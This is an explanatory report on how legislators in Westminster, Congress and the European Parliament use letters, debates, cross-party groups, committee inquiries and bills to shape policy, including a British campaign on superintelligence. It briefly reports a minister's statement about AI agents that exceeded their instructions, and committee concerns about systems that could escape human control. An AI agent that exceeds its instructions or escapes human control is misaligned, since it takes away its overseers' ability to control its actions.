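In May 2017, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives the executive branch its authoritative legal advice, concluded that individual members of Congress have no authority to conduct oversight without a delegation from their chamber. The office reasoned that the power to investigate belongs to the House and the Senate as bodies, and that each chamber delegates it to committees. Even a committee's senior minority member lacks this authority without such a delegation. An agency can choose to answer these members, but it has no duty to negotiate over what it will release.

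Chuck Grassley, then the Republican chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, objected strongly. He argued that every member votes on laws, budgets and (in the Senate) nominations, and needs information to do so whether or not a chair agrees to ask for it. That is a good point about how Congress works, but it gives a member no way to enforce a request. Agencies still answer many letters, particularly from members whose votes they need or who sit on the committees that control their budgets.

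Members also have more formal routes:

- **Questions for the record** are written questions that committee members send to a witness after a hearing. Answers can take months. Nominees awaiting confirmation tend to reply faster, because senators may delay the vote until they do.
- **The Government Accountability Office (GAO)**, which audits the executive for Congress, can investigate a subject at a member's request. It has a legal right to see agency records. It gives priority to work required by law and to requests from committee leaders, so an ordinary member usually needs a chair or senior minority member to sign the request. A GAO report often takes a year or more, but it can find out things that the agencies do not know themselves. In 2021 the GAO reported that 13 of the 14 federal agencies using outside facial recognition systems for law enforcement did not know which ones their employees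 were using.
- **The seven-member rule** is a 1928 statute under which an agency "shall" give the House's main oversight committee, or any seven of its members, information on any matter within the committee's jurisdiction. Five members of the corresponding Senate committee can make the same demand.

The seven-member rule looks powerful for the minority party, which normally has well over seven seats on the House committee and would not need the chair's consent, but it is hard to enforce. In 2017 Democrats used it to demand records about the Trump Organization's lease of a government-owned building in Washington for a hotel. When the agency refused, they sued. A federal appeals court ruled in 2020 that they had the right to bring the case, and in May 2023 the Supreme Court agreed to review that decision. The Democrats then dropped the suit, and the Supreme Court vacated the appeals court's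 judgment. The statute is still in force, but members have no binding decision that a court will make an agency obey it.

### Senator Wyden and the sale of phone locations

The best-known success of a congressional letter on technology began on 8 May 2018, when Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator from Oregon, wrote to the largest American mobile carriers and to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates them. He had learned that Securus, which runs phone services for prisons, let law enforcement officers look up the location of almost any mobile phone in the country. Officers had to upload a warrant or similar document, but Securus did not check that it was genuine.

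The carriers sold access to the location data to middlemen, who resold it. Wyden asked the carriers who was receiving the data and how they checked that customers had consented, and he asked the FCC to investigate. Two days later *The New York Times* reported that a former Missouri sheriff had allegedly used the service to track people, including a judge, without a court order.

In June Verizon told Wyden in a written reply that it would end its contracts with the two main middlemen, and AT&T, Sprint and T-Mobile soon made similar promises. Not all of them kept their word. In January 2019 a reporter for the technology site Motherboard paid $300 to a bounty hunter, who found a phone through a chain of companies that led back to T-Mobile. The carriers then promised again to end the sales.

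The FCC proposed fines in 2020 and imposed them in April 2024, six years after Wyden's letter. The fines totaled almost $200 million: about $80 million for T-Mobile, $12 million for Sprint (by then part of T-Mobile), $57 million for AT&T and $47 million for Verizon. All three companies went to court, arguing among other things that the Constitution entitled them to a jury trial before the agency could fine them.

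Appeals courts disagreed about the fines in 2025. One cancelled AT&T's in April, another upheld Verizon's in June, and a third upheld T-Mobile's and Sprint's in August. In January 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear the AT&T and Verizon cases. The constitutional question affects who ends up with the money and how the FCC can punish companies in future, but not whether Wyden's letter changed the carriers' conduct.

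The evidence that Wyden's letter helped change the carriers' policies is fairly strong. They were selling the data before he wrote, and Verizon announced its change of policy in a direct reply to him about five weeks later. The newspaper story deserves some of the credit, and without Motherboard's later report the sales might have continued despite the promises. Wyden had a specific and embarrassing fact, several companies that each had to answer it separately, and a regulator with the power to fine them, though he had no power to punish anyone himself.

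## Debates, cross-party groups and joint letters

In a debate, a minister has to listen to several members and reply in person, whereas officials can draft the minister's answer to a written question. The member who opens the debate can't make the minister do anything, so its effect depends a lot on how many colleagues turn up and which parties they come from.

### How to get a debate

Most backbench debates in the Commons take place in Westminster Hall, a smaller debating room away from the main chamber. To get a debate, an MP can enter a ballot run by the Speaker's office or apply to the Backbench Business Committee, eight MPs who allocate the time that standing orders reserve for backbenchers. Applicants to the committee fill in a form, choose a chamber and make their case in person. They also need MPs from both sides of the House who will speak, and the committee tells them to find more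 if one side has too few.

Peers often use a question for short debate. One peer puts a question to the government, others speak for a few minutes each, and a minister replies.

| Debate | How a member gets it | Can it end in a vote? |
|---|---|---|
| Westminster Hall | Speaker's ballot or Backbench Business Committee | No |
| End-of-day adjournment debate, Commons | Speaker's ballot or the Speaker's choice | Not in practice |
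| Backbench debate, main Commons chamber | Backbench Business Committee | Yes, though many motions only "consider" a subject |
| Question for short debate, Lords | Ballot, or waiting for a slot | No, because there is no motion |
| Motion to "take note", Lords | Ballot, or time that belongs to a party or the crossbenchers | Not in practice |

A successful backbench motion records the opinion of the Commons but does not change the law or ministers' powers, which come from statute and the royal prerogative. In October 2014 MPs voted by 274 to 12 for a backbench motion to recognise Palestine as a state. Ministers abstained, and Britain did not recognise it until September 2025, under a different government. The Commons treats an order to produce documents as binding, but opposition parties normally move those orders in debating time set aside for them.

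A losing motion can have more effect than a winning one. In October 2011 the Commons rejected a backbench call for a referendum on EU membership by 483 votes to 111, but 81 Conservatives defied their whips to support it. The size of the revolt in his party mattered far more to David Cameron than the result, and 15 months later he promised a referendum.

### Fifteen years of the Backbench Business Committee

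Leston-Bandeira and Thompson (2026), in *The Backbench Business Committee 15 years on*, give the 2011 vote as their best example of a policy change. They studied transcripts of debates since the committee began in 2010 and interviewed MPs, ministers and officials. Only a small number of debates led to an explicit policy change. More often, an MP used a debate as part of a longer campaign, alongside questions, petitions and bills, as Robert Halfon did over hospital parking charges. The researchers give no success rate, so nobody can compare debates directly with amendments.

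Getting a debate is easier than changing policy with one. In the 2019–24 parliament, MPs appeared before the committee more than 400 times to ask for 334 debates, and the researchers found no case in which it turned down an MP who appeared in person. In effect the committee runs a queue, which can be long for the main chamber. In November 2025 it had 17 debates waiting for the chamber and 16 slots available until after the February recess.

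Westminster Hall is often quicker. Former chairs of the committee said they sometimes struggled to fill its slots there, even while many MPs were competing for the same room in the Speaker's ballot. Some MPs did not know that both routes existed. An MP who keeps losing the ballot could therefore try the committee. Jim Shannon, a Democratic Unionist, requested 44 debates in that parliament, about a tenth of the total, while 103 MPs asked only once.

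### All-party groups and who pays for them

Many of these requests come from officers of an all-party parliamentary group (APPG), an informal, registered group of MPs and peers from several parties who share an interest. An APPG can meet in Parliament, publish reports and supply a campaigning MP with speakers from other parties, but it cannot summon witnesses or propose laws.

Each all-party parliamentary group (APPG) must list its officers, its secretariat and the larger benefits it receives from outside sources in a public register. Parliament provides meeting rooms but no staff or money, so a charity, trade association or lobbying firm often runs the secretariat, which finds speakers, writes to members and drafts reports. Lord Clement-Jones has co-chaired the APPG on AI for nine years. For much of that time, the Big Innovation Centre, a think tank, ran the group's secretariat with money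 from corporate sponsors.

By 2023 there were more than 700 all-party parliamentary groups, more than one for every MP. The Commons Committee on Standards had warned that companies and hostile states could use them to buy influence. In July 2023 MPs approved tighter rules, which took effect in stages between October 2023 and March 2024. A group now needs at least 20 members and can have at most four officers, and nobody may be an officer of more than six groups. Foreign governments can no longer provide or pay for a secretariat. Groups that receive more than £1,500 a year must publish a statement of their income and spending. The number of groups fell to roughly 450 by spring 2024, although many new ones registered after that year's election.

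The rules still let companies and campaigners run a cross-party group's secretariat. Critics say this amounts to buying access. Whoever runs the secretariat meets the members regularly, suggests witnesses and writes the first draft of a report that readers may mistake for an official committee's work. Defenders reply that backbenchers have few staff and rarely employ an engineer, and that the register shows who is paying. Disclosure is a safeguard, but a limited one, because the register doesn't show which witnesses the secretariat left out or who wrote a recommendation.

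A ban on outside secretariats might not weaken the largest companies much, because they can go straight to ministers. A charity that can't get a meeting with a minister has more to lose. lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* counts at least 530 AI-related meetings between ministers and the industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025. At the science department, industry voices outnumbered all others by almost nine to one. The article's two writers belong to a community that works with the campaign group ControlAI, but the figures come from official disclosures.

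The European Parliament's equivalent is the intergroup. It needs support from at least three political groups, and its chair must declare any outside help. The leaders of the political groups approve fewer than 30 intergroups per term, so they are harder to set up than APPGs. Outside organisations can still run the secretariat, as Eurogroup for Animals, a campaigning federation, does for the intergroup on animal welfare.

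The US House of Representatives has stricter rules about money. Its caucuses register with a House committee, rely on members' own staff and may not accept private funds or services. Outside groups get round this by working alongside a caucus. For instance, companies and non-profits formed an advisory committee that has long held briefings for members of the Congressional Internet Caucus.

### The campaign on superintelligence

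British campaigners have used debates, a list of supporters and a joint letter to press for controls on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in every field. The main organiser is ControlAI, whose backers include the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*. ControlAI does much of the work of a secretariat for an all-party parliamentary group (APPG), but its list of supporters is not a registered APPG.

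ControlAI began contacting parliamentarians in December 2024 with no existing connections. lgonza reports that by May 2026 about three staff had held more than 160 meetings, and 125 parliamentarians had signed the group's statement. About half of those who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting. Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, put the number of signatories at more than 125 in July.

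In May, 32 of the signatories sat in the devolved legislatures and 93 sat at Westminster, where they made up about 6 per cent of the two Houses. Those 93 were split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, so fewer than 50 were MPs, too few to defeat the government even if all of them had been Labour rebels. By comparison, in the 2000s, 412 MPs signed a motion backing Friends of the Earth's campaign for a climate law. About 200,000 people had written to their MPs, and the government announced a bill 18 months after the campaign began.

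The ControlAI statement is also milder than the campaign's later demands, so a signature on it does not show support for a ban. It describes superintelligence as a threat to national and global security and urges the government to deliver "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", which Labour had already promised.

#### Two debates and the ministers' replies

Kanishka Narayan, then a junior science minister, said in a written answer on 3 December 2025 that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously", according to the UK Parliament. A week later he replied to a Westminster Hall debate on AI safety, which Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, had opened by asking for a cross-party AI bill and perhaps a select committee on AI. Mohamed thanked members of the campaign group PauseAI for helping him prepare. So many MPs wanted to speak that the chair limited them to three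 minutes each, according to the transcript from Parallel Parliament (2025).

Anneliese Dodds, a former Labour minister, asked for a timetable and asked whether a bill would make companies test their most advanced models before release. Narayan replied that existing regulators should handle most AI "at the point of use", for example in recruitment or lending. He added that the government did not "speculate on legislation". He was more forthcoming on narrower subjects, promising to look further at standards for AI that translates British Sign Language (Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety* (2025)).

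The Lords held two short debates in January 2026. On 8 January, Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, asked how the government would keep advanced AI controllable. On 29 January, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked what plans the government had to propose an international moratorium on developing superintelligence. Hunt and another speaker, Baroness Foster, thanked ControlAI for its support.

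According to the transcript (Parallel Parliament, 2026), most of the nine other backbench and opposition speakers in Hunt's debate accepted that superintelligence could be dangerous. They disagreed about what to do, which was a problem for the campaign. Four, including Foster, supported a moratorium or prohibition. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, thought one desirable but impossible in the short term because of opposition from President Trump. Lord Markham, speaking for the Conservatives, feared that a one-sided halt would help North Korea develop superintelligence first. Lord Tarassenko, a crossbencher, called a moratorium unenforceable and asked for a consultation on legally requiring companies to open their models to the AI Security Institute.

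Baroness Lloyd, the minister, neither accepted nor rejected a moratorium. She defended regulation at the point of use, said the government was "prepared to step up" and declined to discuss future legislation. The speakers' disagreement made it easier for her to avoid the question. Tarassenko's request would have been more awkward to refuse, because it was close to Labour's manifesto promise. Five days later another minister told peers the government would "legislate where necessary", according to Westminster Brief (2026).

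#### The letter of 11 September 2026

More than 70 MPs and peers then wrote to the new prime minister, Andy Burnham. They asked him to support the Artificial Superintelligence Bill and to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to pursue an international agreement. The Labour MP Alex Sobel had introduced the bill three days earlier, and Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* says ControlAI drafted it. The signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. The government replied that it did not support the bill, according to Stan's *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* (2026).

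A joint letter has no formal standing in Parliament, and no rule obliges a prime minister to act on it or answer it. Well-known signatories help it get press coverage, but retired officials among them cannot vote in the Commons. This letter also had fewer signatories than the 93 at Westminster who signed ControlAI's broader statement. That may be because the request was more demanding, or because the organisers had less time.

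At Labour's autumn conference Narayan, by now AI minister, argued that Britain had already in effect banned superintelligence. He said it lacked the necessary data centres and energy, and that copyright law made it illegal to train such a model. He did not want to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that John Buyers, a technology lawyer, said Narayan was overstating the law. A developer who copies protected work without permission can be sued by its owners, but that is different from a ban on training.

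#### Whether the government moved

On 30 November, Burnham went much further than his minister, telling the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of Commons committees, that AI systems able to improve themselves were bringing the world to "a dangerous tipping point". He called for international agreement on human control, openness about risks, independent checks and protection against misuse. He also promised to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety through the G20 and to chair a new cabinet committee on AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The announcement did not include a ban on superintelligence or a bill to regulate its development.

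The government therefore moved closer to the signatories on international action but kept its position on a domestic ban. In July, Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the Lords and leads the campaign there, had told Ahmed that success would mean serious investment in British AI and formal recognition of superintelligence as a national and global security threat. Burnham's warning came close to the second aim, but it consisted of a speech and a diplomatic promise and placed no new legal duty on any developer.

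The campaign's role in causing the change is much harder to judge. Burnham's G20 commitment came after the September letter and partly matched it, but he had other reasons to act. The AI Security Institute had just written to him about AI companies using AI to build their next models. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind that weekend, and a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions appeared to have involved AI tools. In September, an Anthropic researcher's public resignation had also drawn attention to the danger.

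Other MPs can also claim some credit. Liam Byrne, the Labour chair of the Commons business and science committee, questioned Burnham at the hearing. Byrne (2026), in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, says many of the prime minister's principles had appeared in the committee's report a fortnight earlier. The campaign probably helped make superintelligence a subject a prime minister had to address, but no public evidence shows that the debates or the letter changed Burnham's mind.

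## Committee inquiries

Liam Byrne could question the prime minister in November 2026 because he chairs a select committee, an official cross-party group of MPs or peers that examines a department or subject. Unlike an all-party parliamentary group, a select committee has its own parliamentary staff, can order people to give evidence and can expect a written reply from the government. It still can't make ministers do what it recommends.

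### How a UK inquiry works

The whole House of Commons elects most committee chairs by secret ballot, and each party's MPs then elect members to fill its share of the seats. The governing party usually has a majority of seats. Labour has seven of the 11 on Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, according to the membership list in its *Guardrails for growth* (2026). A critical report therefore normally needs support from government backbenchers, which makes it harder for ministers to dismiss as opposition politics.

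Committees choose their own subjects and don't need a minister's permission. An inquiry begins when the committee publishes its terms of reference (the questions it wants to answer) and a call for written evidence. An MP who isn't on the committee can suggest a subject or send in evidence, but can't start an inquiry.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which draws its members from both Houses, opened an inquiry into AI in July 2025. It asked whether existing law adequately protected human rights, a question that could cover police cameras, hiring software and the companies that build AI models. People had until 5 September to send evidence, and the committee received more than 70 submissions. Parliamentary privilege protects witnesses from being sued over evidence that a committee accepts, so they can make claims about a company that a newspaper might hesitate to print.

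The committee then held ten public hearings. UK Parliament's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, the inquiry's web page, lists Google's head of human rights as a witness in January 2026 and three regulators in early February. Executives from Meta and Microsoft appeared on 25 February, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, followed that afternoon. Hearing the minister last lets members question him about the earlier evidence.

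Committee staff usually draft the report for the chair, and members go through it in private and can vote on changes. A member who disagrees can propose a rival draft, which appears in the published minutes. Chairs try to avoid open disagreement because a split report gives ministers an excuse to ignore it. Ten members of the human rights committee agreed their text on 9 September, and the committee published it five days later.

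The government is supposed to reply within two months but faces no penalty for being late. The reply normally addresses each recommendation in turn, and ministers often use phrases such as "accept in principle" that commit them to very little. The committee can respond by writing to the minister, calling them back, asking for a debate or opening another inquiry.

The government may also change before a long inquiry finishes. Andy Burnham became prime minister after the human rights committee's last hearing, though Narayan kept the AI portfolio. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) cited his reappointment as a reason to think the evidence was still relevant.

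### Who can compel witnesses and documents

| | Commons select committee | European Parliament committee of inquiry | US congressional committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies and private witnesses | Can summon anyone in the UK | Can only invite them | Can subpoena them |
| Ministers and officials | Cannot summon ministers; officials speak on ministers' behalf | Governments and EU institutions choose whom to send | Can subpoena them, but the president may claim executive privilege |
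| Government documents | Only the House as a whole can order a secretary of state to produce them | Governments can refuse on grounds of secrecy or national security | Can subpoena them, subject to the same claims of privilege |
| Penalty for refusing | In practice, public criticism | None, though Parliament can bar a company's lobbyists from its buildings | Criminal prosecution or a civil lawsuit |

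Most witnesses at Westminster come when a committee invites them. When Rupert and James Murdoch hesitated to give evidence in July 2011 about phone hacking at one of their newspapers, an official of the House delivered a summons, and both agreed to attend. A summons works best on people who care about their reputation in Britain, because the Commons has not fined anyone since 1666 or imprisoned anyone since 1880.

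Dominic Cummings, who had directed the main campaign to leave the EU, refused to appear before a Commons committee in 2018, and the House formally admonished him in April 2019. Less than four months later, Boris Johnson appointed him as his chief adviser in Downing Street. In 2022 the Commons Privileges Committee proposed making such refusals a criminal offence, which would require an Act of Parliament.

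A quarter of all MEPs can request a committee of inquiry into alleged breaches or poor administration of EU law. Parliament proposed stronger powers for these committees in 2012, but national governments objected. Parliament's main sanction against companies is to withdraw their lobbyists' passes, as it did to Monsanto in 2017 and Amazon in 2024 after each declined to attend committee hearings.

American committees have much stronger powers, but the majority party controls them, usually through the chair. A minority member who wants a subpoena has to win a vote, which occasionally happens. In July 2025 Summer Lee, a Pennsylvania Democrat, moved to subpoena the Justice Department's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Three Republicans on her subcommittee joined the Democrats, and the motion passed 8 to 2.

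Someone who defies a congressional subpoena can go to prison. Peter Navarro, a former adviser to Donald Trump, served four months in 2024 for refusing to cooperate with the House committee investigating the attack on the Capitol. But the Justice Department, which is part of the executive branch, decides whether to prosecute. It declined to prosecute Eric Holder, President Obama's attorney general, after the House held him in contempt in 2012. In 2025, with Trump back in office, it stopped defending Navarro's conviction on appeal.

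The House can also sue, but that takes a long time. Democrats subpoenaed Don McGahn, a former White House lawyer, in April 2019 and didn't hear his testimony until June 2021, after Trump had left office. Companies have no executive privilege to claim, so they usually negotiate and hand over at least some of what a committee wants.

### How often governments follow recommendations

Meg Russell and Meghan Benton wrote the main study of what British committees achieve. With Commons staff, they examined the work of seven departmental committees from 1997 to 2010. They sorted recommendations by the size of the change requested, checked the government's replies and looked for evidence of what departments later did. They also interviewed more than 50 people in Parliament and government.

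Governments accepted about 40 per cent of the recommendations and implemented a similar share, according to the Nuffield Foundation, which funded the research. Proposals for small changes did better than average, but about a third of those calling for significant changes also succeeded, a surprisingly high rate for bodies with no power over policy.

Benton and Russell estimated that Commons committees produced almost 1,500 inquiry reports over the period, with about 19,000 recommendations to central government, or roughly 13 per report. Only about a fifth of the recommendations concerned flagship policies. In about 40 per cent, committees asked for a small change or for the government to carry on with what it was doing.

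An acceptance rate can therefore mislead. A committee can raise its rate by asking for less, or by recommending something a department has already decided to do. The rate also gives every recommendation the same weight. The human rights committee, for instance, wants an AI law and a new regulator, and also says Britain should continue to play a leading role in international AI summits. If ministers accepted the recommendation on summits but rejected the one on the law, the two would count as one success and one failure.

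A department may also accept a recommendation and then do nothing, or reject it and quietly adopt it two years later under a new minister. So although the acceptance and implementation rates are similar, governments did not necessarily implement the same recommendations they had accepted. Bates (2017) argues against sweeping claims about how well committees work, because parliamentary influence is hard to measure.

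Benton and Russell's interviews pointed to seven other kinds of influence that an acceptance rate leaves out:

- **Contributing to debate:** a report gives other members, journalists and campaigners arguments they can use.
- **Drawing evidence together:** a department can find the views of companies, academics and critics in one place.
- **Spotlighting:** an inquiry can push a neglected subject up a minister's list of priorities.
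- **Brokering:** questions from a committee can make departments, or parts of one department, share information with each other.
- **Accountability:** ministers and officials have to explain and defend their decisions.
- **Exposure:** a hearing can reveal a failure that the people responsible would have preferred to keep private.
- **Generating fear:** officials take more care over a decision when they expect to have to explain it to a committee.

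The last is the hardest to verify because it is a form of anticipated reaction. The Institute for Government also emphasised these less formal effects in a study based on more than 40 interviews, and urged committees to spend more time cultivating them.

### Five technology inquiries compared

Five inquiries into technology had very different results when judged by the questions used earlier for the smoking ban.

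| Inquiry | What members wanted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid embryos, Commons, 2007 | Licensed research in place of a ban | Change in law, with the committee probably one of several causes |
| Disinformation, Commons, 2017–19 | A regulator for social media and stricter election rules | New information, then a law that ministers had already begun planning |
| Pegasus spyware, European Parliament, 2022–23 | EU-wide limits on spyware | New information, but no general spyware law in response by the 2024 election |
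| Large technology companies, US House, 2019–20 | New competition rules and possible break-ups | New information and two modest laws, but the main bills failed |
| AI and human rights, UK joint committee, 2025–26 | An AI law, a regulator and bans | No formal government response by 1 December 2026 |

#### Human-animal hybrid embryos

In November 2006 scientists in Newcastle and London applied for permission to remove the nuclei from cow eggs and replace them with human DNA. The resulting embryos would be genetically more than 99 per cent human. The scientists planned to extract stem cells for studying disease and destroy the embryos within 14 days. They wanted cow eggs because women donate very few eggs for research.

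The following month the Department of Health proposed to ban the creation of such embryos but keep a power to allow some of the research later. The Commons Science and Technology Committee, chaired by the Liberal Democrat Phil Willis, opened an inquiry in January 2007. In its April report, the committee called the proposal too restrictive and said a regulator should be able to license the work.

Ministers published a draft bill in May that allowed the cow-egg technique under licence but still prohibited "true" hybrids, made by combining human and animal sperm and eggs. Willis then chaired a committee of both Houses that examined the draft and recommended leaving the regulator to decide about hybrids as well. The government dropped the remaining ban. In May 2008, on a free vote, MPs rejected an attempt to prohibit all such embryos by 336 to 176, and the bill became law that November.

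The government's earlier position was on record, and ministers changed it within weeks of the report, in the direction the committee had asked for. But scientists, medical charities and patient groups were lobbying hard for the same thing, and Tony Blair, then prime minister, had indicated sympathy for the research. The committee probably sped up the change and gave ministers a respectable reason for it, though they might well have changed position anyway.

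The research itself produced little. The regulator licensed three projects in 2008, but the scientists struggled to get funding, partly because a new method of turning adult cells into stem cells had made hybrid embryos less useful.

#### Facebook and disinformation

A Commons committee chaired by the Conservative Damian Collins began investigating "fake news" in 2017. In March 2018 newspapers revealed that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. Collins asked Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to appear, but Facebook sent other executives. Zuckerberg lived in California, where a Commons summons has no force. In November 2018 Collins invited members of eight other countries' parliaments to a joint hearing in London, where they questioned a Facebook lobbyist seated beside an empty chair with Zuckerberg's name in front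 of it.

The committee had more success obtaining documents. Ted Kramer, who ran a small American software company that was suing Facebook, had internal Facebook papers that a California court had sealed. Collins learned that Kramer was visiting London and used the Commons' powers to demand the papers. Kramer refused at first, but he handed them over after officials escorted him to Parliament and warned him of the possible penalties. In December the committee published about 250 pages, including evidence that Facebook had let certain companies keep access to data on users' friends after cutting off others. Facebook said that Kramer's company had selected the papers to tell a misleading story.

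In its final report, in February 2019, the committee called for a compulsory code of ethics for social media companies, enforced by an independent regulator. Two months later ministers proposed a legal duty of care and a regulator, and these became the basis of the Online Safety Act 2023.

The inquiry revealed new facts about Facebook and may have strengthened the case for a regulator, but it probably did not cause the online safety law. Ministers had promised such a law in May 2018, before the committee published even its interim report, and children's charities were campaigning for a duty of care. The final Act also left most lawful disinformation aimed at adults outside its main duties.

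#### Pegasus spyware

Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group, can take over a phone, read its messages and switch on its microphone. In July 2021 an international group of journalists reported that governments had used it against reporters, lawyers and politicians. The European Parliament set up a committee of inquiry in March 2022. Its rapporteur was Sophie in 't Veld, the Dutch liberal who had earlier pursued Clearview AI.

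An NSO representative told MEPs that the company had sold Pegasus to customers in 14 EU countries and had ended its contracts with two of them. Polish ministers refused to meet a visiting delegation in September 2022, and other governments answered questions in general terms or cited national security. The committee had to rely heavily on journalists, technical researchers and people whose phones had been hacked.

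In June 2023 Parliament adopted the committee's recommendations by 411 votes to 97. Parliament called for common EU standards on when governments may use spyware, proper court supervision and a European laboratory to examine phones. The Commission did not propose a general law in response, and that November Parliament passed a resolution complaining about the lack of action.

One law, the European Media Freedom Act of 2024, does limit the use of spyware against journalists, but the Commission had proposed it while the inquiry was still collecting evidence. In Poland, prosecutors began investigating past surveillance after voters removed the government in October 2023. The inquiry may have helped keep public attention on the scandal, but the election explains much more of the change.

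#### The largest technology companies

In June 2019 the antitrust subcommittee of the US House Judiciary Committee opened an investigation of Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google. Its chair, the Rhode Island Democrat David Cicilline, had the majority's support and could threaten subpoenas. The subcommittee collected nearly 1.3 million documents, and all four chief executives testified by video in July 2020. The documents included a 2012 message in which Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg discussed buying Instagram partly to neutralise a possible competitor.

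The final report, in October 2020, proposed forcing dominant companies to separate some of their businesses, banning them from favouring their own products and making it harder for them to buy rivals. Republicans on the subcommittee did not endorse it, though some agreed with much of its diagnosis. The Judiciary Committee approved six related bills in June 2021. Only two became law, both as part of a December 2022 spending package. One raised the fees for reviewing large mergers, and the other made it easier for states to keep antitrust cases in the courts they chose.

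The investigation also influenced the executive through its staff. Lina Khan, who had worked on the report as a subcommittee lawyer, became chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, in June 2021. The Justice Department sued Google two weeks after the report came out, and the FTC sued Facebook in December 2020, but these lawsuits are weaker evidence of influence because both agencies had been investigating since 2019. Courts ruled against Google in 2024 and in favour of Facebook's parent company, Meta, in 2025.

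#### AI and human rights

The human rights committee's report has 59 numbered findings, 20 of them formal recommendations (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*). The most important recommendation is for a dedicated AI bill that would sort AI systems by risk, require prior approval for those that could seriously harm human rights and place duties on everyone in the supply chain. The committee argued that current law falls mainly on the organisations that use AI, although developers are often better placed to prevent harm.

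The bill would also require organisations to say when they use AI in ways that significantly affect people. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) adds that including a human in an automated decision does not by itself make that person's involvement meaningful. A single independent regulator would write codes of practice, take complaints and punish companies that broke the rules. The committee also wants the law to give full effect to the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which Britain has signed but not ratified.

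The committee wants to make some uses of AI illegal, including subliminal techniques and software that guesses people's emotions, with the exact list to follow a public consultation. It also wants to prohibit very powerful systems, such as superintelligence, that risk widespread harm or could escape human control. The report's press release does not mention this second ban. Alex Sobel, the committee's chair, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill the day before members agreed the report, although Lord Alton chaired the meeting at which they agreed it.

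On the day of publication, a government spokesperson said Britain was "leading global efforts to test and understand AI", according to The News International's *UK Parliament urges comprehensive AI bill to tackle human rights threats* (2026). The spokesperson did not commit the government to a bill. The formal reply was due by 14 November. It had not appeared by 1 December, according to the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), in which ten campaigners and researchers urged Burnham to introduce the law.

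The government did act on AI during this period, mainly on security. A week before the report, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, had told MPs that ministers were responding to several incidents in which AI agents had exceeded their instructions. In October the government proposed powers to inspect AI companies and test their systems (Smith, 2026, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*). The proposal partly addressed the committee's complaint that regulators lacked the power to test systems before release, but the summer's incidents more likely prompted it. Ministers had accepted neither the new regulator nor the wider human rights protections.

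### Why some inquiries moved policy

Strong legal powers don't explain which inquiries succeeded. The embryo committee changed, or helped change, a central policy without summoning anyone. Cicilline's subcommittee had the strongest powers of the five and obtained the most documents, but its main bills never got a vote in either full chamber. Access to documents helps most when the public doesn't know what a company or government has done, and much less when the facts are available and the disagreement is about what to do.

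Timing mattered more. The embryo committee reported while officials were still writing the draft bill, and the government had already left itself a way to relax the ban. Ministers could change one clause without abandoning a law or finding new money. By contrast, the Pegasus committee asked national governments to restrict their security services, and the human rights committee asked for a whole new system of regulation from ministers who had delayed an AI bill for two years.

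Benton and Russell likewise found that committees had most influence when they were strategic, timely or persistent, and they criticised committees for doing too little to follow up on past reports. Willis could press his case again because he chaired the committee on the draft bill. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, one of the three cases in the Institute for Government's study, had a similar advantage. Ministers set it up in 2012 while preparing a banking bill, and its members used that bill to press for their proposals, including tougher rules for senior bankers.

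*Guardrails for growth*, which Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published on 18 November, identifies ten gaps in Britain's AI safeguards. They include the lack of mandatory incident reporting, independent checks on companies' safety claims, protection for whistleblowers and a power to stop a dangerous model. The committee also wants a general legal duty on developers to prevent harm, but ministers could close some of the gaps without accepting that duty.

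Byrne questioned Burnham soon after the report came out. Burnham's call for independent checks addressed one of the ten gaps. The committee's report did not prompt the proposed inspection and testing powers, which the government had announced a month earlier. The government's formal reply is due in January 2027.

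## Bills introduced by individual members

Any MP, peer or member of Congress can write and introduce a bill, whereas a select committee can only recommend legislation. Very few of these bills pass, but governments sometimes adopt one or copy part of it into their own legislation. Even a bill with no chance of passing can make ministers explain why they oppose it.

### Four routes at Westminster

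A private member's bill goes through the same stages as a government bill but gets far less time in the Commons. Its prospects depend heavily on how the member introduces it.

| Route | How a member gets it | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Commons ballot | Random draw of 20 MPs early in each session | Best of the four; the first seven MPs can each expect up to a day's debate |
| Ten minute rule | An MP books a slot and makes a speech of up to ten minutes in the main chamber | Good publicity, but no priority for later debate |
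| Presentation | An MP gives notice and a clerk reads out the title, without a speech | Poor, unless nobody objects to the bill |
| Lords bill | Any peer can introduce one, and a ballot sets the order of the first 25 | Peers usually debate it, but it then needs an MP to sponsor it and time in the Commons |

In May 2026, 485 MPs entered the ballot, the most in ten years, according to Care Not Killing (2026), a group that campaigns against assisted dying. Each had about a 4 per cent chance of being drawn and a 1.4 per cent chance of a place in the top seven. MPs can enter without naming a subject (Countryside Alliance, 2026), so campaign groups approach the winners after the draw with bills they have already drafted.

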